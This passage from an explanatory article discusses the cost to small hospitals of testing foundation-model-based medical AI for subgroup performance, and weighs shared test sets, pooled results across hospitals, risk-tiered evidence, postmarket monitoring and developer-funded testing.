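| CHAI model card | Recommended | Finished system in its setting | Developer |

### Can small hospitals afford it?

Foundation models cut the cost of building a model much more than the cost of testing it. A small hospital may also see too few patients from some groups to measure reliably how well the model works for them, however much it spends on testing.

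If regulators demanded a full test at every hospital, some hospitals would go without useful tools, and their patients may have the fewest specialists to turn to. Kiraly and colleagues hope that base models will widen access to AI in places with few resources. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The concern is legitimate, although the Chamber represents device makers and base-model suppliers, who would bear much of the cost of testing.

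A tool with a subgroup gap can still help everyone. For example, a clinic without a radiologist might miss 300 of every 1,000 tuberculosis cases in each of two groups. If an AI tool cut that to 100 in group A and 200 in group B, rejecting it because of the gap would leave both groups worse off. But if the tool missed 400 cases in group B, it would harm patients in that group, and the clinic can't tell which situation it is in without results for group B. The possibility that an unequal tool helps everyone is a good reason to make testing cheaper and to compare the tool with the care patients now receive, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

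Shared test sets would spread part of the cost. The FDA is considering common benchmarks for generative AI devices, which would let reviewers compare products on the same cases. An organisation could collect enough cases from small groups once and run many downstream models on them, but it would have to keep the cases out of base models' pretraining data. A shared set can't reveal a problem caused by one hospital's camera or mix of diseases, so some local checking would still be needed.

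Hospitals can also pool their results. With 20 cases from a small group, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Pooling the results of ten such hospitals would reduce it to about 6 points. This works only if they all use the same encoder, head and threshold. If each hospital trains its own head on a free encoder, they have ten different models and cannot combine the results as a test of a single model. Small hospitals therefore have good reason to share a finished model, even when building their own would be cheap.

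Testing can also depend on how much harm an error could do. The FDA's discussion paper ranks generative AI functions by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. By the same logic, a model that discharges patients without review needs much stronger evidence than one that only moves some X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list. The device industry's two main US associations have asked the FDA to make a similar distinction between complex and simple AI in its 2025 draft guidance, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. Regulators would need to consider the harm to the worst-served group, because a tool that is low-risk for most patients can be dangerous for a few.

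The FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies bring such products to market, supports this because premarket studies can bankrupt a company and miss failures that appear only in use. But missed cancers in a small group of patients can take years to show up, and those patients would bear the extra risk. Until there are enough cases to evaluate the model in that group, a clinician can review its results for those patients, as NICE requires for DERM.

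A developer who sells one model to many hospitals is in the best position to pay for the large test, and can spread the cost across its customers. If 100 hospitals buy a model tested on 20,000 patients, each pays the equivalent of testing 200. The work left to a small hospital is then more manageable. It can compare its patients and equipment with those in the developer's test, check false alarms by group, and send the cases the model missed to the developer to be pooled with those from other hospitals.
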